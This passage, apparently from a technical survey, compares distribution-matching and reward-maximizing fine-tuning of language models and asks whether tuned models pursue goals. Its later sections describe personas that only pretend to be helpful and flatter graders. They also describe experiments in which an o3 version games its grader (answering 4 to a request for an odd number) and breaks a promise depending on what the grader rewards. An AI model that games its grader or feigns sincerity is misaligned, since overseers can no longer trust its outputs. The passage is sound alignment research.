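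With the full method, the two Qwen2.5 models reached 40.9% and 50.4% on the mathematics benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter model reached a Codeforces rating of 2048, compared with 1904 for FlowRL and 1936 for DeepCoder, which used an improved version of GRPO. Liu, Xu and colleagues then tuned two larger Qwen3 models on which FlowRL failed to converge. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 74.5% before tuning, 75.8% after GRPO and 78.3% after GFlowRL. The 235-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% before tuning, 82.4% after 100 steps of GRPO and 83.4% after 30 steps of GFlowRL.

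The experiments on the larger models, Qwen3, are probably the fairer comparison. For the Qwen2.5 models, the PPO, GRPO and FlowRL scores are the ones Zhu and colleagues reported, but the two papers list different settings, including 16 training answers per prompt instead of eight and a different sampling temperature at test time. Those differences may account for some of GFlowRL's eight-point lead over GRPO on the smallest model. GFlowRL led GRPO by 2.5 points on one Qwen3 model and 1.0 point on the other.

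### Same target, same divergence

Both methods minimize reverse KL to a tilted distribution, as KL-penalized reward tuning does. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for samples from the current model, the average gradient of their squared loss is twice that of the reverse KL. They also rewrite their objective as expected reward plus the log probability under the base model plus the entropy of the tuned model. The last two terms sum to −KL(π||a), the usual penalty. It is therefore unclear why FlowRL should cover all the good answers if penalized reward tuning doesn't.

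With a verifier and a small β, FlowRL and GRPO with a KL penalty both have targets close to the filtered distribution, so their targets don't explain the difference in their results.

FlowRL's stated target suggests a much stronger pull toward the base model than its loss contains. A c of 15 appears to correspond to β = 0.067, but the loss divides by length, which changes the target. Liu, Xu and colleagues show that, for answers of equal length, this multiplies the effective c by the number of tokens. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the effective c is 15,000, which gives a β of about 0.00007.

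A single update shows the same thing. Suppose tuning has made each token of an answer 10% more likely on average. After division by length, the terms that compare the tuned model with the base model contribute about 0.1 to the mismatch, while the reward contributes 15. If we ignore the 0.1, the update raises each answer in proportion to its normalized reward minus a baseline, which is almost what GRPO does without a KL penalty. GFlowRL's penalty was negligible as c went from 1 to 15, which would also explain why its accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2%.

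When answers differ in length, the division also favors longer ones. If the base model solves a problem a tenth of the time and most of its correct answers have the same length, the target makes a typical correct answer 10 times as likely as before. It makes a correct answer twice as long 100 times as likely as before.

The remaining difference is how each algorithm estimates and limits its updates. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set fraction since the batch was generated. FlowRL limits an answer's weight, but the answer still affects the update after reaching the limit. This could help rare solutions, though nobody has isolated the effect. The weights matter, since the smaller FlowRL model scored 26.7% without them, well below PPO and GRPO.

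### Matching within a group of samples

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) blames reverse KL for GRPO's loss of variety and counts FlowRL among the methods at risk. But its argument treats GRPO as the zero-temperature limit, where the target distribution contains only the best answer. Minimizing forward KL to that target would also produce only that answer, so the argument shows a problem with the temperature, not the direction of the divergence.

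Their own method, distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), sets a target over only the answers that the model has just generated, so it doesn't have to sample from a target over all texts. Each answer's target share is proportional to exp(r(x)/α), where α is a temperature. If those answers were the four replies in the running example, once each, the shares at α = 1 would be 0.10 for A, 0.28 each for B and C, and 0.34 for D. The algorithm computes the model's own shares from each answer's average log probability per token, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares. Li and colleagues call this an approximation to forward KL, and prefer it because a forward KL gradient can grow without limit. They add this loss to GRPO's.

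The larger change is in the target, because these shares ignore the base model. B was 3.75 times as likely as C before tuning, but DMPO pushes the two toward equal probability per token. In this respect, its target is closer to the equal-probability target of GX-Chen and colleagues than to the tilted distribution. DMPO can act only on answers in the group, so it cannot reinforce a good answer that the model never samples.

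Li and colleagues tested DMPO on problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where many solutions are valid but few are good. They scored each solution by its quality relative to a conventional solver's. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems shown as images, compared with 38.4%. However, the matching loss alone scored 38.5% on the images, almost the same as GRPO, so the gain came from combining it with GRPO. Training with DMPO also produced lower entropy than training with GRPO, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DMPO works by keeping the model's output varied.

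A different method with the same initials changes the direction of the divergence but keeps the usual target. In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use importance weights to fit the tilted distribution by forward KL. They train diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order, and report gains of up to 39.6 percentage points over earlier reinforcement learning methods. But those earlier methods rely on crude approximations of the probability of a whole text, which takes a lot of computation to find for a diffusion model. The new loss avoids some of these approximations as well as changing the divergence.

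### A test on moral reasoning

One might expect matching to do especially well on moral dilemmas, because they often have several defensible answers. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MoReBench, a benchmark with detailed, expert-written criteria for each case. One part covers everyday dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a named ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The reward is the weighted share of desirable criteria that an answer meets minus the weighted share of undesirable ones, so it lies between −1 and 1. During training, a small Qwen model that had learned from GPT-5's judgments applied the criteria. It agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the everyday dilemmas and 69% on the theory-based cases.

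The comparison included REINFORCE++, a version of REINFORCE that normalizes rewards across the whole batch, and DAPO, a version of GRPO with separate limits on how much probabilities can rise and fall. The table gives the average score over eight answers.

| | Dilemmas, Qwen 7B | Dilemmas, Llama 8B | Theories, Qwen 7B | Theories, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
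| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning does not need an algorithm that seeks diversity. DAPO scored highest in every column of their results table, but FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column. A study that compared FlowRL with only those two reward maximizers would have reached the opposite conclusion. FlowRL's lead author also worked on this study, so a careless implementation is unlikely to explain why FlowRL scored below DAPO.

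To explain the result, they collected 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions and plotted them in two dimensions by meaning. In the six cases they show, answers to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas formed one. When asked whether a fashion blogger should praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities, models trained with FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++ all listed the pros and cons, then recommended an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand. Covering more of the high-scoring answers brings little benefit if they are all alike.

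This explanation is plausible for the study's reward, but six maps are weak evidence, and such maps can distort distances. The shared criteria may have produced the similarity by rewarding a balanced discussion of every side. The test also scored only average reward, so a model that always argued from one ethical tradition could score as well as one that drew on several. The study therefore cannot show whether a wider range of answers would serve people better.

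### Targets drawn from human choices

In preference matching, the target distribution reproduces the spread of human preferences. If people choose D over B 55% of the time, the model should produce D in 55% of the cases where it produces either B or D. Under the usual preference model, the target probabilities are then proportional to exp(r(x)), so the running example has the same target as the group of four above: 0.10, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.34.

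KL-penalized tuning does not match the human preferences even at β = 1, because it multiplies the human odds by the base model's odds. D would appear in only 7.5% of the cases where the reply is B or D. Matching the preferences requires replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight one, which removes the base model from the target. This works for four replies but not for all texts, because nonsensical texts vastly outnumber sensible ones and would take nearly all the probability unless their rewards were hundreds of units lower. A practical version must therefore restrict the target to sensible replies in some other way.

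In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues treat people's choices as evidence about an unknown target language model, which they try to recover. They propose three objectives (preference maximum likelihood, preference distillation and reverse KL minimization) and prove that the error of each shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of data points. In their experiments, preference distillation equaled or beat both standard tuning from human feedback and Direct Preference Optimization, which fits a model to comparisons without a separate reward model.

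One objection to the standard objective is that it encourages deterministic solutions. With finite rewards and a positive β, the tilted distribution is not deterministic, but rewards fitted to a few comparisons may not stay finite. If all three people who compared D with B chose D, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite and the tilt gives B no probability, even though three choices are poor evidence that nobody would ever prefer B.

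### Matching the frequencies of an attribute

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) returns to the kind of requirement that Khalifa and colleagues called a distributional constraint. The method, developed at Meta, sorts outputs into categories and trains a model to produce those categories in stated proportions. It needs neither λ nor Z, because it can count how often each category appears among the answers to a prompt.

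Suppose the target is equal use of five languages, and a group of 16 answers includes eight in English and two in Hindi. English has a frequency of 0.5 and a target of 0.2, so each English answer gets a forward KL reward of 0.2/0.5 − 1 = −0.6. Hindi has a frequency of 0.125, so each Hindi answer gets 0.2/0.125 − 1 = 0.6. Under reverse KL the rewards are −0.92 and 0.47. These are the pseudo-rewards of Go and colleagues, applied to categories instead of whole texts. The algorithm takes a weighted average of the KL reward and a correctness reward, then updates the model with GRPO.

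Kulkarni and colleagues tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. They first used supervised training to make the model use all five languages in each set, because it otherwise wrote almost entirely in English or Python. They then tuned it toward two targets, one that divided the answers equally among all five languages and one that divided them equally among only three.

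Training on correctness alone made the model favor Chinese on one mathematics dataset, Spanish on the other and Python for programming. Every matching run with the equal target came closer to that target than the best run trained on correctness alone. However, matching lowered pass@1 by between 1.2 and 8.5 percentage points. In programming, the typical score fell from 37.9% to between 31.7% and 35.2%. The second target itself caused some of the loss, because it excluded Python and C++, the model's strongest languages.

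No divergence was best in every test. Forward KL came closest to the target when the model only had to choose among equally correct options, but reverse KL usually came closest when correctness also counted. Some runs nearly stopped using a required language. If all 16 answers are in Spanish, they receive the same matching reward, which GRPO subtracts out, so nothing brings the other languages back. A model could also match the target exactly while giving only one solution in each language, because the method counts only languages.

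### How much the comparisons settle

FlowRL's results against GRPO have varied between research groups. In the original paper, FlowRL led by 3.2 and 10.1 points on mathematics. When Li and colleagues ran both methods on a different seven-billion-parameter model, FlowRL scored 40.2% on mathematics and GRPO scored 42.5%, while FlowRL led by half a point on the image problems. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had no incentive to get the best results from either.

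Unequal tuning could account for differences of this size. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tried four values of c on the same six benchmarks used for the main comparison, but they ran the reward maximizers with the training library's standard recipes. At c = 5, the smaller model scored 31.3%, below both PPO and GRPO. A better recipe can also help a reward maximizer. On moral reasoning, DAPO, which still maximizes reward, beat GRPO by 0.14 to 0.19, more than FlowRL did.

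Most of the comparisons use models of four to eight billion parameters. GFlowRL's lead was smallest on the largest model, but that model already scored above 80%, which left less room for improvement. It is therefore unclear whether the advantage shrinks as models get larger.

The choice of metric matters most. Average accuracy with a verifier is expected reward on test problems, so FlowRL and GFlowRL have mainly shown that they can raise reward well. This is better evidence for their estimators and stabilizing techniques than for matching as an aim. In the experiments where the target conflicted with reward, matching reduced accuracy. The theorem provers of Kruszewski and colleagues gained coverage but lost first-attempt accuracy, and MaD-RL produced the requested mix of languages but fewer correct answers.

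## Whether a matched model can be said to maximize anything

People who expect tuning to produce models that pursue reward often base this on the word "maximize" in the training objective. The matching account seems to remove that basis. If training only moves a model toward a target distribution, perhaps the finished model samples from that distribution without trying to maximize anything.

### The case for a model without a maximizing goal

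Suppose training has worked perfectly and the model's output is the tilted distribution at β = 0.1. In the four-reply example, the model gives D, the best reply, 28% of the time, and otherwise almost always gives B or C. The model can give D, but further training toward the same target would not make it do so more often, whereas an agent that wanted the highest reward would always give D. The model also gives B 3.75 times as often as C, although the two earn the same reward, because the base model did. It is natural to describe the model as giving the replies the base model would give, conditional on evidence that the reply is good.

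The case against describing a matched model as a reward maximizer is stronger when the target is a proportion. If the target is that half of all biographies be about women, no reward on single outputs has that distribution as its only maximizer.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley's view of a language model as a generative model fits this reading. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops a related idea, treating a pretrained model as a predictor of the text the world produces. A prompt conditions the predictor on some text having appeared, and KL-penalized tuning can condition it on things that are hard to put in a prompt, such as "the text meets these criteria". Conditioning on a later event also changes the probability of earlier ones. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. A predictor can therefore begin a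 text differently because of how the text must end, without wanting that ending.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument about a proposed system called Scientist AI. The system would estimate the probability that a candidate answer to a question is true by weighing many theories that explain the data. It could be built with generative flow networks, the source of FlowRL's loss. Each query has exactly one correct probability under the system's world model, so a perfectly trained system could not pick a different probability in order to influence the world.

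### The same model as a maximizer

The equivalence between KL-penalized tuning and matching works in both directions, so the tilted distribution is the only one that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty. B and D have the same penalized reward, so by that standard giving B instead of D is not a lapse. The same reasoning applies to the biographies. With the right reward for biographies of women, the half-and-half target is the only distribution that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty.

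A defender of the matching account can object that reward minus a penalty is an odd thing to want, because ordinary goals concern outcomes, such as a correct proof or a satisfied user, while the penalty depends on how probable the model makes its own reply. This objection has some merit, but the objective still includes the reward, just as a person who keeps to old habits while pursuing a goal still has that goal.

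The equivalence isn't much evidence for maximization either. Any distribution that gives every text some probability maximizes some penalized reward. Even the base model does, with a reward of zero for every text. The existence of such a reward is therefore no evidence that a model has a goal.

The contrast between the two accounts also depends on β. At β = 0.02, the tilt gives D a probability of 99.9%, and the model's replies would be almost indistinguishable from those of an agent that always chose the best reply. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common, and many recipes have no penalty. Hubinger and colleagues note that without a penalty the Bayesian update is infinite, as if the evidence were absolute truth. The argument from suboptimal replies is therefore weakest for models tuned with very small penalties or none.

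When a verifier provides the reward, even a very low β leaves the correct replies B, C and D in the same proportions as before fine-tuning. The model could still have a goal, since an agent that wanted only to pass the verifier would have no reason to prefer one correct reply to another and might well choose among them by habit.

### Prediction and planning in one formula

A language model has to produce the tilted distribution one token at a time. Let s be the beginning of a text, and let W(s) be the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's ways of completing it. The tilted distribution then gives the next token t the probability

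p(t | s) = a(t | s) · W(s followed by t) / W(s).

To match the target, the model must give more probability to tokens that tend to lead to high-reward endings. If a filter replaces the reward, W(s) is the chance that the base model's completion of s will pass. In Kim and colleagues' example of a filter against the word "malaria", that chance is 55% at the start of a text and 10% once the text has begun with mosquitoes. The matched model therefore begins with mosquitoes 9% of the time, compared with 50% for the base model.

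One can describe this as inference, where a text that never mentions malaria probably isn't about mosquitoes, or as planning, where the model avoids mosquitoes because they would lead to a forbidden word. Both descriptions give 9%. In reinforcement learning, W is the exponential of a value function (up to a factor of β), which a planner uses to judge how promising a position is. A perfectly matched model needs the effect of a value function at every token, but it could get that effect from learned habits without searching through possible endings.

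Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found signs of such look-ahead in models tuned from human feedback. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from a Llama 2 model's internal activations, which tokens it would write up to three places beyond the next one. The classifier did better on the tuned model's own text than on the base model's. The tuned models also repeated long phrases across samples. In 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60, on average. Li, Shi and colleagues compare these phrases to an outline that lets the model predict where its answer is going.

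"Predicting vs. Acting: A Trade-off Between World Modeling & Agent Modeling" concludes that models which act must make their own future predictable, which makes them somewhat worse at predicting other text. The tuned models were worse than their base models at predicting web pages, news and even chat data, and they remained worse after both had further training on the same kind of text. If tuning had only conditioned a predictor that was still intact, one might expect further training to undo the effect more easily. However, the retraining was limited, and a narrow target distribution would also produce predictable text. Look-ahead is evidence that a model organizes its answer in advance, which it could do without pursuing reward.

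### Goals inside the target

Even a perfect predictor can produce goal-directed text, because people have goals and wrote most of the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes this point about ordinary language models. A prompt can evoke a particular kind of writer, and the model may then infer a goal not stated in the prompt and write as someone with that goal would. Some of the people it can imitate would deceive others to protect themselves. A model that matches a distribution containing such writers reproduces their behavior as often as it occurs in that distribution.

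Tuning adds a further difficulty, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as a problem of identification. If a developer rewards helpful answers, the model could learn the condition "this is a very helpful AI" or the condition "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both are consistent with high scores during training, but they can lead to very different behavior later.

Suppose that 90% of the base model's good answers come from a sincere persona and 10% from one that is only pretending to be sincere. If both earn the same reward, the tilt leaves the odds at 9 to 1. If the pretender flatters the graders and earns 0.2 more, a β of 0.1 multiplies its odds by 7.4, and its share rises from 10% to 45%. At β = 0.05, its share rises to 86%. So even when fine-tuning is described as distribution matching, the reward can still select a persona that the developer would reject.

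Whether the tuned model is a pretender or only predicts one affects the remedy. If it is still a predictor, developers can look for a safer condition and choose a reward that selects it. If it has become an agent with its own objective, changing the condition may only change how it pursues that objective. Even a predictor shouldn't be trusted while it predicts a pretender. Hubinger and colleagues observe that one shouldn't trust a human who was doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence either.

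Hubinger and colleagues call the more hopeful possibility the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and regard it as plausible but uncertain. They give two accounts of how tuning could instead turn a predictor into an agent:

- A model that predicts people needs some machinery for working out how people pursue goals. At first, tuning selects a prediction of a very helpful agent. Further training may then discard the rest of the simulation and use that machinery directly to choose the model's own outputs.
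- A tuned model must store its condition in its weights, whereas a prompted model receives it as input. "Behave like the right sort of helpful agent" may take a lot of information to specify. An agent with a simple goal of its own could work out during each conversation what would score well, so training that favors simple solutions may favor that agent.

A KL penalty, or mixing some pretraining into the tuning, helps most in the first case because it requires the model to remain able to predict text in general. It helps less in the second, where the worry is about which solution is simplest.

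*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* responds to these problems by proposing to train a different kind of system from scratch. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument for one version, a predictor whose training data distinguishes a claim about the world from the fact that somebody made the claim, so that a stated goal is something to explain rather than adopt. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain assumptions. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and the assumptions include that this pattern is rare before training and that no training signal directly encourages it.

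That argument gives little support to the claim that reward-tuned language models have no goals, because a Scientist AI estimates whether statements are true, while a tilted model produces text that scores well under a reward. If misleading answers score well, tuning directly makes them more likely.

### The exchange over conditioning and human feedback

In an online exchange, alignment researchers argued over whether tuning from human feedback turns a language model into an agent while conditioning leaves it a simulator. They used "conditioning" to mean training the model to predict texts that each begin with the rating people gave them. A user then prompts the model with a high rating and lets it continue.

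The researcher who proposed the contrast argued that human feedback trains an agent that acts in a world made of text and steers each passage toward preferred endings. A conditioned model is meant to reproduce the whole range of texts with a given rating. A user can also ask for a score that people regularly reach, which makes the model less likely to exploit the raters' mistakes than a search for the highest score would. The researcher conceded that conditioning is a harder task and tends to give worse results.

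A critic asked why reinforcement learning should produce agents when imitating capable agents does not. Pretraining already imitates people, and both methods produce a model that assigns probabilities to the next token. The critic cited OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which learned to imitate highly rated samples but showed the same loss of variety that observers had blamed on reinforcement learning. The proponent suggested that imitating a model's own best samples may amount to a step of reinforcement learning. The critic thought overfitting was at least as likely to explain the loss of variety.

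The proponent also offered a way to locate the agent. Write the tuned model as π(x) = a(x) f(x), so that f(x) is the factor by which tuning has changed each text's probability. The KL penalty then works like a budget that the "agent" spends on changing those probabilities. For the tilted distribution,

log f(x) = r(x)/β − log Z,

so f depends on nothing but the reward. In the running example at β = 0.1, f is 14 for D, 1.9 for B and C, and about 0.0001 for A. This neatly separates habit from reward, but only on paper. The network computes π, and nothing in the formula implies that it stores a and f separately.

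The participants also discussed how a model reaches its distribution. Forward and reverse KL have the same optimum when the network can represent the target, so a matching method and a penalized reward maximizer could produce identical outputs on every training prompt. Anyone who infers a goal from those outputs must ascribe it to both models or to neither. But models with identical outputs can still differ internally. One participant imagined tuning a model to look truthful to a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations, and then training a second model to imitate the first one's text. The first model may have learned activations that fool the probe, while the second would have had no incentive to learn them.

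The participant described the first model as "fighting" its overseers, and a skeptic objected that this sounded like anthropomorphism. The example works without the metaphor, because one can run the probe on both models. It shows that how a model is trained can matter even when the outputs are the same. It doesn't show that a matching objective is safer, because the example depends on whether training put pressure on the probe.

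### What an objective says about the trained network

The skeptic's more general point was that we know exactly what each model was optimized for, but not what either model is optimizing. Turner's (2022) *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the fullest argument for distinguishing the two. In policy-gradient training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can, training strengthens the habits of recognizing trash, picking it up and dropping it in. These habits need not include any thought about reward. A robot that later learns about the button has no obvious reason to press it, because training never rewarded it for doing so.

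Turner disputes the claim that training, by selecting for high reward, should also select for models whose goal is reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that care about fitness as such. If a robot earns reward exactly when trash reaches the can, training selects for the goal of getting trash into the can as strongly as for the goal of getting reward. If the can is also the only red object in the room, training selects for the goal of reaching red objects too.

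Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This definition is useful here because it doesn't depend on how we describe the training. A model that matches the tilted distribution might or might not make that choice, and we can't tell which from either J_β or KL(π||p).

Turner argues that maximizing reward in training doesn't give a model the aim of getting reward, and extends the argument to loss functions in general. This makes it as much a problem for the matching account as for the reward account. Minimizing a divergence doesn't give a model the aim of matching a distribution either. Anyone who accepts the argument also can't conclude that a model has no goals just because training matched it to a target.

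Turner's argument concerns what training is likely to produce, so it doesn't rule out a network that learns to pursue reward. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this happens, and cites an argument by the writer Gwern that it happens with a broad range of algorithms. Language models are a harder case than the robot because pretraining changes the starting point, in ways that *Reward is not the optimization target* acknowledges it doesn't analyze. A pretrained model has read about rewards, graders and AI systems that try to please them. If it reasons about its grader early in tuning and this helps it earn reward, training can strengthen that reasoning.

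Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting reward on the current task is only one of several motives that would lead a model to score well in training, and that others are comparably plausible. These motives carry different risks. A high score therefore doesn't establish whether a model has a goal or, if it does, which one.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A less demanding approach is to measure how well a goal predicts what a model does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. The paper's measure is relevant to tilted models because it doesn't require an agent to choose the best action every time.

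For a single choice among n options, the measure works as follows. Given a utility u(x) for each option, a goal-directed system of skill k chooses x with probability

q_k(x) = exp(k u(x)) / Σ exp(k u(y)).

At k = 0 it chooses at random, and as k grows it always chooses the best option. The goal-directedness of an actual system π is

max over k of E_{x∼π}[ log q_k(x) ] − log(1/n),

which is how much better the goal predicts its choices than a uniform guess does. A mouse that always moves toward cheese, when it could go left or right, scores ln 2 = 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. Negative values of k are allowed, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative sign.

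If the base model were uniform, q_k would be exactly the tilted distribution when k = 1/β. Real base models are far from uniform, so a uniform guess is a poor standard of comparison. A natural change is to use the base model instead. Then q_k(x) is proportional to a(x) exp(k r(x)), and the score measures how much better q_k predicts the replies than a does. The table gives both versions for the four-reply example, with the reward as the utility.

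| | Compared with a uniform guess | Compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 (for avoiding reward) | 0 |
| Filtered distribution | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Tilt, β = 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| Tilt, β = 0.05 | 0.64 | 2.58 |
| Always D | 1.39 | 3.91 |

Under the uniform version, the base model's tendency to give A counts as a mild aversion to reward. In the other version, the best fit to a tilted model has k = 1/β, and the score equals KL(π||a), the model's divergence from the base model. By this measure, a perfectly matched model is goal-directed toward its reward and becomes more so as β falls, with no threshold at which it changes from a sampler into a maximizer.

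MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very insightful, because any fixed behavior fits some utility function perfectly. The table avoids this problem by fixing the reward in advance, but it still can't show whether a model is optimizing for reward or for something that accompanies reward. In one of their experiments, an agent in a small grid always took the best route to a goal region. As the region grew, the agent's score for the true goal fell, because it became easier to succeed by accident. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest squares, as if only those were its goal.

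Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is a reason to give up on an objective measure of goal-directedness. A goal can always be described in finer detail, and a system's behavior may fit several descriptions equally well. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, a theorem prover's goal could be to write a valid proof, something Lean accepts, or the sort of proof that Lean has accepted before. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They add that a system's choices may depend on other agents, which quickly makes the calculation intractable.

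Their criticism is a good reason not to treat the numbers in the table as measures of how much a model wants something. It matters less when comparing particular hypotheses about a model's goals, because different goals lead to different behavior when circumstances change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using such changes to separate true goals from ones that merely fit the model's behavior under the original conditions.

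### Evidence that would discriminate

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed accordingly.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact Python construction, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code, and the "grader gap" is the difference in how often they use list comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor.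 Without the opposing authority, a model might use list comprehensions only because it had read about them or thought the user wanted them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. In another test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version's decision to keep the promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. One late version, asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. Turner defines a reward optimizer by this choice, although a single case doesn't show that the model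 makes it reliably.

The method also worked when the answer was known in advance. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the correct authority each time. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, the gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

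These results count against the idea that tuning only gives a model fixed preferences among texts, because such a model would have no reason to side with the grader when its beliefs about the grader changed. They don't refute every version of the conditioning hypothesis, since a predictor that had learned the condition "this is an AI that does what its grader rewards" would produce the same results. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

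Further experiments could help distinguish a simulated persona from an agent with its own objective. If the behavior belongs to a persona, it should weaken when the context calls for a different writer, such as the author of an old encyclopedia, while an agent's own objective should persist. The conditioning hypothesis also predicts that, on new prompts, two replies with equal rewards should keep their base-model odds relative to each other, and a reward gap should multiply those odds by exp(gap/β). Large departures that track the model's beliefs about its current grader would suggest that the model is doing something other than conditioning.

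Researchers could test whether the matching objective itself makes a difference by tuning two copies of a base model until they earn the same reward, one by matching a fixed target and the other by maximizing reward without a penalty. A much smaller grader gap in the matched copy would be a reason to describe it differently. If researchers could also find where each model represents its grader, they could alter that representation directly and check whether the replies depend on it, without first teaching the model false beliefs.

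## What staying close to the base model does and does not limit

Whatever goals a tuned model has, how much worse it can behave than the base model depends partly on whether it maximizes reward or matches a distribution. Suppose the base model writes code with a hidden security flaw once in a million replies, and the reward cannot detect the flaw. If flawed code happens to score slightly higher, a reward maximizer could end up writing it every time, while a model that exactly matches a filtered version of the base model's distribution could not.

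### A cap on every probability

In the filtered distribution, p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z. Since the filter b(x) is never more than 1,

p(x) ≤ a(x) / Z.

Summing this over all the texts in which an event E occurs gives p(E) ≤ a(E) / Z, so no event can become more than 1/Z times as likely as under the base model. In the four-reply example, Z is 0.40, so the cap is 2.5 and the flaw would appear at most 2.5 times in a million replies. The cap holds for every event, including harms nobody has thought of.

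Under the tilted distribution with graded rewards, D becomes 14 times as likely at β = 0.1. As β goes to zero, the factor approaches 50, because D's probability rises from 0.02 toward 1. If the best reply had started at one in a billion, the factor would approach a billion. These large factors depend on the graded reward. With a verifier, the factor stays under the filter's cap of 2.5 at every β.

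A limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a limit on the ratio, because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. A model with a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the base model, the same as the filtered distribution's, could write flawed code in 8.8% of its replies, 88,000 times as often as the base model.

The filter's cap is highest where tuning is most useful. If the base model proves a theorem once in a thousand attempts, the cap for that prompt is 1,000. Caps also multiply over a series of replies. With ten prompts and a cap of 2.5 on each, a harmful pattern spread across all ten replies could become about 9,500 times as likely. Harms that add up from one reply to the next rise by a factor of at most 2.5.

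### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a similar safeguard for AI agents in general, called a quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. This is a filtered distribution in which b(x) is 1 when the expected utility reaches a threshold, and Z equals q (apart from ties at the threshold).

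In the running example, a threshold of 1 makes the filtered distribution a 0.4-quantilizer. A 0.1-quantilizer would take all of D's 0.02 probability and fill the remaining 0.08 from B and C in their original proportions, so it would output B 63% of the time, C 17% and D 20%, for an expected reward of 1.04. A 0.02-quantilizer would always output D.

Taylor proved that, for any cost that is never negative, a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the limit is 10 times. No other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. Under the guarantee, each action's probability can be at most 1/q times its base probability, and a quantilizer gives the highest-utility actions that maximum until the probabilities add up to 1. This cap also helps with an old objection to agents that settle for "good enough", that they might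 build a maximizer to do their work. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as the base distribution.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is useful by splitting true performance into the stated reward and an unstated part. If the unstated part is never positive and averages at least −k over human demonstrations, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average stated reward minus k/q. No such guarantee exists if the unstated part can be very good as well as very bad. Suppose half of ordinary actions gain 1,000 and half lose 1,000 that the stated reward ignores. Imitating people would average zero on the unstated part, but a 0.5-quantilizer might choose only from the losing half and average −1,000.

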